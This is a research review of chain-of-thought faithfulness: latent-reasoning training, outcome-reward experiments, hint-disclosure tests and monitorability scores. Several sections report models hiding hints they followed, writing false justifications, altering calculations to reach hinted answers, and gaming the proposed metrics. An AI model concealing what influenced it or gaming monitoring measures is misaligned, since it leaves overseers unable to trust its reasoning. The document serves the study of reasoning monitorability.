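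Each model was tested in two modes. In fully latent inference, the model passes through six hidden states and then answers. In partly written inference, it passes through two hidden states and is supposed to write the remaining steps. The table averages results from the two checkpoints of the last stage.

| Start | Training | Fully latent: accuracy | Fully latent: responsiveness | Partly written: accuracy | Partly written: responsiveness |
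|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | Standard | 89.6% | 0.101 | 89.5% | 0.101 |
| Epoch 5 | Latent supervision | 95.6% | 0.296 | 84.6% | 0.274 |
| Epoch 5 | Stage replay | 91.7% | 0.093 | 83.6% | 0.532 |
| Epoch 5 | Both remedies | 95.8% | 0.282 | 88.0% | 0.555 |
| Epoch 15 | Standard | 94.1% | 0.133 | 94.1% | 0.136 |
| Epoch 15 | Latent supervision | 96.7% | 0.292 | 86.7% | 0.214 |
| Epoch 15 | Stage replay | 91.1% | 0.126 | 81.2% | 0.565 |

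In the fully latent mode, latent supervision raised final responsiveness from 0.10 to 0.30 in the runs from epoch 5 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.15 to 0.24), and accuracy rose too. The supervised model answered both versions correctly for about 115 of the 405 pairs, compared with 36 for the standard model. But latent supervision did not prevent the loss of responsiveness, and the final supervised model still failed to follow about 70% of the edits. The two models were about equally responsive at the first checkpoint of stage 3, and the supervised one was more responsive only from stage 4 onwards.

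The shortened schedule may also exaggerate the improvement a full run would show. The original COCONUT model trained for up to 50 epochs and ended with a responsiveness of 0.17. Compared with that model, latent supervision did not improve accuracy, and its gain in responsiveness was smaller. No run tested whether the advantage would last through 50 epochs.

Stage replay made no measurable difference in the fully latent mode. In the partly written mode, it raised responsiveness from 0.10 to 0.53 but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. The standard model performed almost the same in both modes, which suggests that it rarely wrote out steps when it could. Cui and colleagues observed this directly in a COCONUT model on GSM8K. When they gave it fewer hidden states than in its last training stage, it often skipped the remaining steps and went straight to the answer. They suspect that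 later stages overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones, a problem stage replay is designed to prevent.

With the same weights, the replay model followed 53% of the edits in one mode and 9% in the other, so responsiveness depends on how the model produces its answer as well as on what it has learned. A model that still writes the last step can probably copy the edited link into it, as in the early stages of the original run. Replay preserved that ability but did not extend it to the hidden states.

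Combining the remedies gave the model both improvements. In the fully latent mode, its accuracy was 0.96 and its responsiveness was 0.28, about the same as with latent supervision alone. In the partly written mode, its responsiveness was 0.56, about the same as with replay alone, but its accuracy was four points higher.

The model that wrote all its steps was still the most responsive, at 0.725, well above any of the retrained models. It also answered both versions correctly for more of the pairs, 54.8% compared with 48.9% for the combined model in its partly written mode.

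### Why the repair was only partial

One possible reason is that the training puzzles did not change, so a model could still get every answer right by rejecting the candidate that descends from the second starting node. Latent supervision makes this shortcut less useful for the intermediate categories, but the last target is the beginning of the answer, and the shortcut can supply that.

It is also unclear whether the supervised hidden states contribute to the improved answers. Jin and colleagues measured how the retrained models responded to edited questions, but did not report what happened when they replaced those models' hidden states. A model can learn to store the right category in a hidden state and still get its answer from the question. This would explain why the noise Cui and colleagues added barely affected the Llama version of *SIM-CoT* on ProsQA.

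The evidence from Cui and colleagues has the opposite gap. They made a COCONUT model's answers depend on its hidden states by mixing stages and by training only the next step in the early stages, but they did not test the model on edited questions. In both studies, mixing stages was not enough by itself when the reasoning was fully latent. Applying both tests to both kinds of retrained model would show whether the remedies fix the same problem.

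### What the trajectory added

Jin and colleagues argue that these experiments depended on having a trajectory. The trajectory showed that there was responsiveness to preserve, and it linked the loss to a stage change that removed the text target for another step. From this they knew where to add supervision and what it should predict. They could also retrain checkpoints saved before the loss.

The argument is strongest for the delayed run, because the trajectory led to a prediction about timing that could have proved wrong. It is weaker for the remedies, because neither group that proposed one first tracked responsiveness across checkpoints. Wei and colleagues supervised individual hidden states, and Cui and colleagues mixed training stages. A trajectory gives researchers a reason to choose such a remedy, but they can also choose it for other reasons.

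The delayed run also shows only that the stage change causes the loss, not which part of the change is responsible. The stage change removes a written step that the model could read when answering, removes the target for that step, and adds a hidden state. Latent supervision most directly restores the target but recovers only part of the lost responsiveness, so the missing text probably matters as well. Hao and colleagues also trained a variant with nothing in place of the removed steps. Tracking its responsiveness would show whether the loss requires hidden states at all.

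The evidence for the remedies comes from one task and one model with 124 million parameters. Each remedy produced similar gains from both starting points, but both sets of runs continued the same original training run. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for the variation between training runs, which was considerable in the original experiment. Jin and colleagues describe the remedies as a proof of concept.

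## Reinforcement learning on 40 reasoning tasks

COCONUT stopped following edits as its training schedule removed the targets for its written steps. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has no such targets. The model writes its own chain of thought, a program checks the final answer, and the reward depends only on that check. This method, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is now a standard way to make models better at reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used it on 40 tasks and measured accuracy separately from how much the model depended on its written steps.

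### The same reward for used and unused steps

Yu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO samples several responses to the same question, compares their rewards, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-reward responses more likely.

For the recipe that needs 6 eggs for 4 people, three of eight responses might give the right number for 10 people, which is 15. All three would earn the full reward, whether or not the model used the reasoning it wrote. In the first, the model writes that each person needs 1.5 eggs and uses that step to get 15. In the second, it writes the same step but works out 15 directly from the question. In the third, it writes only that it will scale up the recipe, and then answers 15.

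The update also makes everything in a correct response more likely, including text that contributed nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* gives the example of the phrase "Let me think", which receives the same update as the calculation 23 + 45 = 68.

In the forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph argues from this that written steps can persist because they used to accompany correct answers, even if they no longer help produce those answers. He compares such steps to vestigial organs.

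The reward favours whichever strategy succeeds more often. If a model is right 90% of the time when it uses its steps and 60% when it answers directly, responses that use the steps get more reward on average. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at answering directly, and disappears when the two strategies are equally accurate. Biddulph describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. The outcome depends on how often the model reasoned explicitly before training and on how hard the task is to solve in one pass through the layers. He suggests that even in a 20-line proof, a model might work out five lines at once and still write each of them down.

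His evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 7 billion parameters to decide loan applications by a simple rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote an analysis first. When Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, forced it to begin with its recommendation, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for an analysis.

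Biddulph concludes that the analysis was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, but the results are less conclusive. If each of the two possible recommendations was right half of the time, guessing would score 50%, and the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing when it skipped the analysis.

A commenter objected that a penalty for long responses would probably remove unused steps. Biddulph agreed but warned that a penalty might teach the model to hide more reasoning in fewer words, or to write nothing. Chains can also shrink without an explicit penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training with rewards based on the likelihood of an answer, in domains where no program can check whether the answer is correct. The chain of thought shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered, possibly because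 shorter chains earned higher rewards early in training.

### Causal importance of reasoning

To measure step dependence, Yu and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, as Lanham and colleagues had done, but they recorded probabilities instead of checking only whether the answer changed. Suppose the model reads a question q, writes a chain of T tokens and answers y. The researchers keep the first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to its original answer:

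pₖ = p(y | q, t₁ … tₖ)

The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full chain, p_T:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS( Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T) )

Bernoulli(p) describes a choice with two outcomes, here the answer y with probability p and any other answer with probability 1 − p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1 when measured in bits. For two probabilities it equals

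JS = H((pₖ + p_T)/2) − ½ H(pₖ) − ½ H(p_T), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a chain has four parts and the model becomes confident only towards the end.

| Part of the chain kept | Probability of the final answer | Divergence from the full chain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| First half | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| First three quarters | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| All of it | 0.9 | 0 |

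The average is about 0.30. If the probability were 0.9 throughout, every divergence would be 0, and so would CIR. The answer y doesn't have to be correct, so a model can have a high CIR and get every question wrong.

CIR also depends on where the decisive step comes in the chain. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first of ten equal parts, CIR is about 0.05. If it rises only with the last part, CIR is about 0.48, even though the answer depends just as much on the decisive step in both cases. A low CIR can therefore come from a model that ignores its chain or from one that solves the problem in its first line and uses the rest to check the solution.

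*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar measurement to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole. If a small part of the chain is already enough to earn the reward, the model may have taken a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a problem's ID number.

### Sufficiency of reasoning

The second measure concerns the text itself. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears word for word in the chain, then give what remains to another language model, the verifier. The verifier has to follow the written steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is

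SR = 1 if verifier(q, t′) = verifier(t′), otherwise 0

where t′ is the chain without the answer. The average over many questions gives a score between 0 and 1.

In the recipe example, if the chain contains 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and 1.5 × 10, the verifier reaches 15 with or without the question, so SR is 1. If the chain contains only a plan to scale up the recipe, the verifier may reach 15 when it has the question but has no numbers to calculate with otherwise, so SR is 0.

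Two chains with the same final answer can thus have the same CIR but different SR. They can also have the same SR but different CIR because, as Jia, Benton and Easley point out in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a chain can contain enough information for the answer without the model using it.

SR is a lenient measure, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because the verifier can fill in steps that a chain leaves out. They also instruct the verifier to reply "no answer found" if it cannot answer, and the formula would count two such replies as a match. Jia and colleagues mention a similar problem with a related test, which a model can pass simply because its outputs are uninformative. In practice, vague chains scored close to 0, so such matches don't seem to have inflated the results much.

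A chain could also score well by repeating the question, since the verifier would then have the question in both conditions. The stricter variant, SR−, removes both the answer and paraphrases of the question from the chain.

### Results on 40 tasks

The tasks come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of automatically scored puzzle, including small Sudokus, ciphers, family relationships and matrix operations. Yu and colleagues chose 40 on which Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, initially did neither very badly nor very well. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, but not with this kind of reinforcement learning. For each task, they trained it on 20,000 questions and let it write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

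CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17, which is close to what we would expect if the reward neither increased nor decreased dependence on the chain. A reward that discouraged dependence on the chain should have lowered CIR on far more than half of the tasks. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

Tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40, p = 0.01), and the same was true of SR (rank correlation 0.62). Biddulph's argument predicts this, because training would mostly preserve the model's existing habits. But the correlation could also reflect the tasks themselves, since a puzzle that a model can solve in one pass will give a low CIR both before and after training.

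Gains in accuracy were not significantly correlated with gains in CIR (correlation 0.17, p = 0.31), though 40 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Gains in accuracy did correlate with gains in SR. The results also differed by model size.

| Model | Correlation of accuracy gain with CIR gain | Correlation of accuracy gain with SR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 (p = 0.0003) | 0.45 (p = 0.01) |
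| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 (p = 0.31) | 0.57 (p = 0.0001) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 (p = 0.26) | 0.17 (p = 0.39) |

Yu and colleagues found that the 3B model's CIR and SR both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. The smallest model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, while the 7B model more often ended with high SR.

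By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, Llama 3.2-3B wrote "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, copied from the prompt's description of the format. The training algorithm does not seem to cause such empty reasoning. On five tasks, GRPO and a variant called DrGRPO produced much the same text, including identical one-sentence plans for Sudoku and futoshiki.

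*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that RLVR substantially strengthens the causal structure of a model's reasoning. Both findings can be true, but of different tasks. Yu and colleagues themselves saw CIR rise from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

The 40-task comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it cannot show whether CIR rose on some tasks before it fell.

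### Training without any written reasoning

If the chain of thought adds nothing on the low-scoring tasks, a model should learn them equally well without writing one. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a second set of models with the same settings but a prompt that made them answer immediately.

They then compared the final accuracy of each reasoning model with that of its direct-answer counterpart. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, it was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the direct-answer model. On tasks where at least one of the scores was high, it was on average 18 points more accurate.

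This helps resolve the ambiguity in CIR. If the low scores had come from models that solved each problem in their first line and then checked it, removing the chain should have lowered accuracy. It did not, so unused reasoning is the more likely explanation. The 18-point gap shows that the same reward can produce useful reasoning on a task where the model gains from it.

The control compares different models, however. The direct-answer model had to learn to answer without written steps, and its success does not prove that the reasoning model uses the same method. Cutting the chain tests the reasoning model itself, but under conditions it was not trained for. Neither test is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses and their results agree here.

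### A geometry task and a matrix task

In the advanced geometry task, one question asks for the orthocentre of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. As training went on, Qwen2.5-3B wrote out slopes, then equations for the lines and finally the calculation of their intersection. Both CIR and SR rose. However, an appendix reports that both scores fell for the same model and task, and describes a chain that shrank to an instruction to use the orthocentre formula. That statement appears in a discussion of the other models, so it probably names the wrong model.

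On the matrix task, by contrast, accuracy could improve even though CIR and SR fell. Each question lists operations to carry out in order, such as removing a column, replacing every 8 with a 6 and mirroring the result along a diagonal. After training, the model typically restated this list as a plan and then gave a final matrix without writing any of the intermediate ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this result to shortcuts, but they did not test edited questions, so the model might instead be carrying out the operations in its layers.

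Rising scores do not guarantee correct reasoning either. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. After reinforcement learning, the model described it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues present this as an example of a longer and clearer chain. It is easy to follow, and the model may even have used the triangle to get its answer. But the chain earned the full reward even though it described the wrong shape.

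### A small number of expert traces

Yu and colleagues suspected that some models never learned to use their reasoning because they rarely wrote useful reasoning. To test this, they used a stronger model, o3-mini, to write clear step-by-step solutions for eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near 0. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the reasoning but not the separate final answer.

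The table shows approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without expert traces, CIR halved from about 0.1 early in training and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With the larger sets of traces, CIR and SR kept rising during reinforcement learning, and accuracy reached roughly 50–63%. On the matrix task, a model trained on 64 traces wrote out the matrix after each operation.

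Fine-tuning changed the conditions of Biddulph's race. The reward was the same, but the model now had a written method that worked better than answering directly, so responses that used it scored higher. Accuracy also rose, so the traces, which work through to a solution even without the separate answer, must have taught the model something useful about the tasks as well as a more informative style.

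These results provide the test of step dependence that Misra and colleagues left out, although on different tasks. Just two traces were enough to stop SR from collapsing, even though the training set had 20,000 questions.

### Rewarding CIR and SR directly

Expert traces require a stronger model that can already do the task. The other remedy needs none. Yu and colleagues added one of their measures to the reward during reinforcement learning:

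reward = score for the answer + α · SR, or reward = score for the answer + β · CIR

To save computation, they calculated CIR at only ten points in each chain. A weight of 1 worked best for both.

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. Three more runs with a CIR reward weighted at 0.8 also finished with similar accuracy, although models trained with the ordinary reward learned faster at first. According to a language model judge, the new chains more often contained concrete steps and explicit calculations, but their wording became less varied.

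When the extra reward has a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained chain gets the same reward as a right answer with a vague chain, so it is somewhat reassuring that accuracy did not fall. But on tasks where the original model was almost always wrong, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

Some published examples show the limits of this. In one puzzle, the task is to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with a CIR reward named a standard programming method, listed about 40 apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557. The model trained with an SR reward counted ten swaps for each of two possible patterns, then gave −1 as the minimum. Both chains contain many specific steps that a verifier could try to follow, but the reasoning doesn't make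 sense in either.

### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that works well on ordinary chains may stop working when a model is rewarded for raising it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewards based on the text of a chain can favour plausible over faithful reasoning, because a reward model has no access to the computation behind the text. SR has this weakness because the verifier reads only what the model wrote.

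Yu and colleagues developed SR− because they were concerned about one trick, repeating the question in the chain. Chains from models trained with either extra reward still scored higher on SR− than chains from ordinary training, so repetition does not explain the improvement.

SR− does not address other ways of raising the score. For instance, a model could give away its answer in different words, because the program deletes only exact matches. Yu and colleagues checked SR with a second verifier, which agreed almost perfectly with the first (correlation 0.97), but both were small OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes. SR− also does not show whether a model can raise CIR without relying more on its reasoning.

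Under the CIR formula, a model could raise its score by delaying the decisive step. In the earlier example, moving that step from the first tenth of the chain to the last raised CIR from 0.05 to 0.48, although the answer depended on the step in both cases. A CIR reward therefore encourages a model to postpone the useful part of its reasoning, or to cut anything that would make the answer likely early in the chain.

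A separate group (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *CRoS*) tested the rewards on a different model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on logic puzzles about people's relationships and on number-grid puzzles called Survo, then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds and on five unfamiliar tasks. They gave the extra reward only for correct answers. The table also includes their own method, CRoS, which shuffles the lines of a chain and rewards the model if this makes the original answer less likely.

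| Reward | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Average chain (tokens) | Informative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 | 52% |
| With CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 | 31% |
| With CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 | 54% |

The CIR reward cut the average chain to a sixth of its length, and a language model rated the steps as less informative. Only 30% of the chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. Accuracy on familiar tasks barely changed, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had also found. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward. A model trained with an SR reward did not show this drop and scored 43.8% on the unfamiliar tasks.

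Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute the short chains to how truncation removes information. A model that writes little of use has to guess when its chain is truncated, so its answer changes more often. This explanation fits a reward for changed answers better than it fits CIR. If a model guesses after every prefix and after the full chain, the probability of its answer hardly changes and CIR stays near 0. To earn a high CIR, the model must become more confident by the end, which it can do with a short chain that gives the answer late.

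A CIR reward is not consistently harmful, though. When the same group trained on Survo alone, the CIR reward raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 39.2% to 43.4%. When the group trained on five kinds of game, accuracy was 39.2% with the CIR reward and 40.8% with the ordinary reward. The effect on the text also differs from that in the first study, where CIR training made the chains more concrete. The Qwen models in that study had often been writing almost nothing of substance, so there was less substance to lose than in a model that already wrote long chains.

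CRoS avoids rewarding missing information, but the group calculates its score with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The score therefore measures how the original model responds to shuffled steps, and the trained model could score well without relying on those steps itself. CRoS also made the model more likely to adopt wrong answers suggested in the question and less likely to decline questions it should not answer.

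Jia and colleagues modify the weight update and leave the reward unchanged. In one version, the model writes its responses as usual, but when the training program calculates the update, the part of the model that produces the answer can use information from the question only if the chain has carried it over. Another version blocks only the learning signal along the direct path from question to answer. Because neither version adds a reward, the model cannot increase its reward by writing chains that merely look important.

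Jia and colleagues report that these changes shifted their measures towards greater use of the chain in tests on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics. But the restriction applies only during the update. When the model answers a user, it has access to the question again and can use any direct route to the answer that it learned before.

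## How disclosure in reasoning traces changes during reinforcement learning

Disclosure changes during reinforcement learning, often rising at first, and its changes don't track those in accuracy. This happens even though an ordinary outcome reward is the same whether or not a response discloses that the model followed a hint. Yu and colleagues' two measures do not cover disclosure.

### The hint test

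To measure disclosure, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the chef in the recipe problem wrongly suggests 20 eggs and the model switches its answer to 20. The reasoning discloses the influence if the model writes that it will trust the chef, but not if it only finds a reason to allow 2 eggs per person.

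Anthropic ran this test on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Some hints were fairly neutral, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and that the correct answer was A.

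Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. A model's disclosure rate for one kind of hint therefore does not measure its general openness. Chains that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

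### An early rise and a plateau

The researchers expected outcome-based reinforcement learning on difficult problems to increase disclosure, because a model that needs its written reasoning more should use it more, and should then be more likely to write down whatever influenced it. They tested this by training an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on challenging mathematics and coding problems.

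Disclosure rose early in training, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. A relative gain of 63% would take a rate from 10% to about 16%. Disclosure then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training, so the model still did not mention most of the hints it used.

Disclosure may plateau because training can teach a model to write out more of its work, which may include hints, but the reward gives it no further reason to mention them. Anthropic also points out that the test questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, so the model could follow a hint without writing about it.

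In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false justification instead. Heavy reliance on a hint therefore does not by itself lead a model to disclose it.

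### Scoring the monitor's judgments

A disclosure rate counts only the cases in which a hint had an effect. A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads the reasoning, could catch all of those by flagging every response, but its judgments would then be worthless. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, therefore used a score called g-mean², which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used in *Monitoring Monitorability*:

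g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The monitor, another language model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), judged whether the hint had meaningfully influenced the answer and whether the text explicitly mentioned the hint. Its true positive rate is the share of hint-influenced answers it flagged, and its true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers it did not flag.

The calculation needs a correction, because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without any help from the hint. Let p₁ be the share of responses that match the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share that match it when the hint is absent. The hint then accounts for about (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the matching answers, and

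true positive rate = share of matching answers flagged ÷ [(p₁ − p₀)/p₁], with a maximum of 1

true negative rate = √(share cleared without the hint × share cleared when the model saw the hint but did not follow it)

Suppose a model answers "20 eggs" 10% of the time without the chef's remark and 50% of the time with it. The remark then accounts for (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 80% of the "20 eggs" answers given with it. If the monitor flags 48% of all the "20 eggs" answers given with the remark, its true positive rate is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. If it clears every response without the remark and 81% of the responses that rejected the remark, its true negative rate is √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. The score is the product of the two rates, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

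The score does not measure the share of hints that a model discloses, and even a useless monitor scores higher when the hint has less influence. A monitor that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.25 if the hint caused all the matching answers, but 0.5 if it caused only half of them. The score can therefore rise during training because a hint has become less influential, even if the reasoning discloses no more than before. Xiong and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding questions on which the hint had no positive effect and test sets on which its overall effect was below 5%. In the main tests, they sampled only four hinted responses per question, so the averages are more reliable than the scores for individual questions.

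### Gains before and after step 300

Xiong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 800 steps. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought. The training rewarded correct answers, with a small extra reward for the required format, and no part of the reward concerned hints.

The training data came from mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. Instruction-following tasks set constraints that a program can check. Each model had a separate training run on each kind of data, one on all four kinds together, and one on everything except instruction following. The table shows how the score changed on tests of science, code and general knowledge, averaged over both models.

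| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Change from that peak, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Every mixture gained more in the first 300 steps than in the next 500, the pattern Chen and colleagues saw in Claude. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards that result because the early gain uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps. Even a score that only fluctuated would show an early gain and little improvement afterwards. This bias is unlikely to explain gains of 0.15 or more, but the science result should be treated with more caution. Science training slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on science questions and considerably lowered its score on code.

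Training on all four kinds of data produced the largest total gain, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to diversity. But the full mixture also had more problems, 18,600 compared with 5,000 for mathematics. If every update used 128 problems, the mathematics run went through its data about 20 times and the full mixture fewer than six. Less repetition could explain part of the advantage.

The researchers also trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction-following data alone. The table gives the highest average score in each run.

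| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four kinds together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Instruction following added late | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data raised the peak in both models, whether it was added at the start or late in training. The late version also trained for 400 more steps than the others, and no run spent those extra steps on more of the original data, so the longer training may explain some of its gain. In the DeepSeek model, training on instruction following alone did worse than training on the mixture without it, so the data seems to help most in combination with other tasks.

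### A weak link with capability

Across checkpoints, the correlation between monitorability and task performance was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, which would not be expected if monitorability were a by-product of better reasoning. In the DeepSeek model, the correlation was positive in mathematics but often negative in other subjects. In Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Instruction-following training made the DeepSeek model substantially worse at the other tasks.

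A model's skill at following instructions did not explain the benefit of instruction-following data either. Among models that had not trained on such data, that skill correlated weakly or even negatively with monitorability. Xiong and colleagues think the training itself matters, perhaps because it rewards a model for keeping track of everything the prompt requires, but they did not test this explanation by isolating that part of the training.

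Although accuracy does not predict the score, successful learning seems to affect it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the DeepSeek model for 400 steps on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The average score was 0.39 after easy problems and 0.36 after mixed ones, but 0.21 after hard ones, which the model had solved in at most 8 of 16 attempts. Task performance was also much lower after the hard problems. Because there were few correct answers to reward, training may have changed the model too little to improve either the score or task performance.

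This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' idea that demanding problems encourage disclosure, because a problem that is hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be easy for Claude. But it suggests that demanding problems have this effect only when the model can solve enough of them to learn from them.

When the researchers doubled the length limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although task performance improved slightly. They suggest that a higher limit encourages diffuse reasoning that is harder to monitor.

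### What accompanied the gains

Reinforcement learning usually narrows the range of responses a model produces. Xiong and colleagues measured that range as the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over a whole response. Checkpoints with lower entropy had higher monitorability scores in most tests. For the DeepSeek model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the correlation was about −0.82.

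The researchers suggest that the model settles on a few patterns of reasoning that happen to be easier to monitor. Entropy and monitorability both change during training, so their correlation cannot show that one causes the other. Sampling from the same checkpoint at different temperatures would be a more direct test, because it narrows or widens the model's range of responses without retraining.

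They also examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly the calculation at one token draws on each earlier token. Scores tended to be higher when the reasoning or the answer put more attention on the prompt, and lower when the answer put more attention on the reasoning. The researchers conclude that the gains came from narrower output distributions and closer attention to the prompt, "rather than stronger causal reliance on reasoning traces".

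The link with the prompt makes sense, since a model that attends more closely to the prompt may be more likely to mention the hint it contains. The evidence about reliance on the reasoning is weaker. Attention weights from each token add up to 1, so more attention to the prompt means less attention elsewhere, and the reasoning is an obvious place for it to fall. Attention weights also don't show whether the information a model draws on changes its answer.

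In the same paper, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a written draft and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They also checked whether the model's answer changed when it had to respond immediately after the draft instead of writing further explanation. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores also depended more on the draft in most tests. In the DeepSeek model, the two measures agreed on competition mathematics but varied much more on general questions.

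For Qwen3-4B, the gains in disclosure seem to have accompanied stronger dependence on at least part of the written text. But altering the conclusion tests whether a model adopts an answer already in the text, not whether it uses the steps leading up to it. For most of the tests, a stronger model had written the original drafts, so a model may treat its own reasoning differently. The paper's evidence leaves open whether disclosure and dependence on the steps rise together.

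### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually follows other kinds of training, which may already have changed how a model treats hints. In a forum post, Dhoot compared four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses) and, finally, reinforcement learning.

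He chose 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that the base model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. He then planted a wrong answer in a block of metadata and collected 20 responses to each question from every checkpoint. Another language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the influence of the planted answer.

The base model followed the hint in about one in ten responses and had the highest concealment rate of the four, mostly because of the format of its responses. In 85% of the concealing responses, it produced very long text that often repeated the question and did not mention the metadata. In others, it gave its answer before the reasoning or wrote no reasoning.

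After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the hint almost twice as often as the base model but concealed it in only 43% of those cases, the lowest rate of any stage. It frequently derived the right answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and then gave the hinted answer anyway. After DPO, concealment rose to more than half, and the model often changed a constant or a sign partway through its calculation to reach the hinted answer. Reinforcement learning made little difference to concealment, although the final model was the least likely to follow the hint. Dhoot describes the declines in hint following after DPO and after reinforcement learning as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a final rate below the base model's one in ten.

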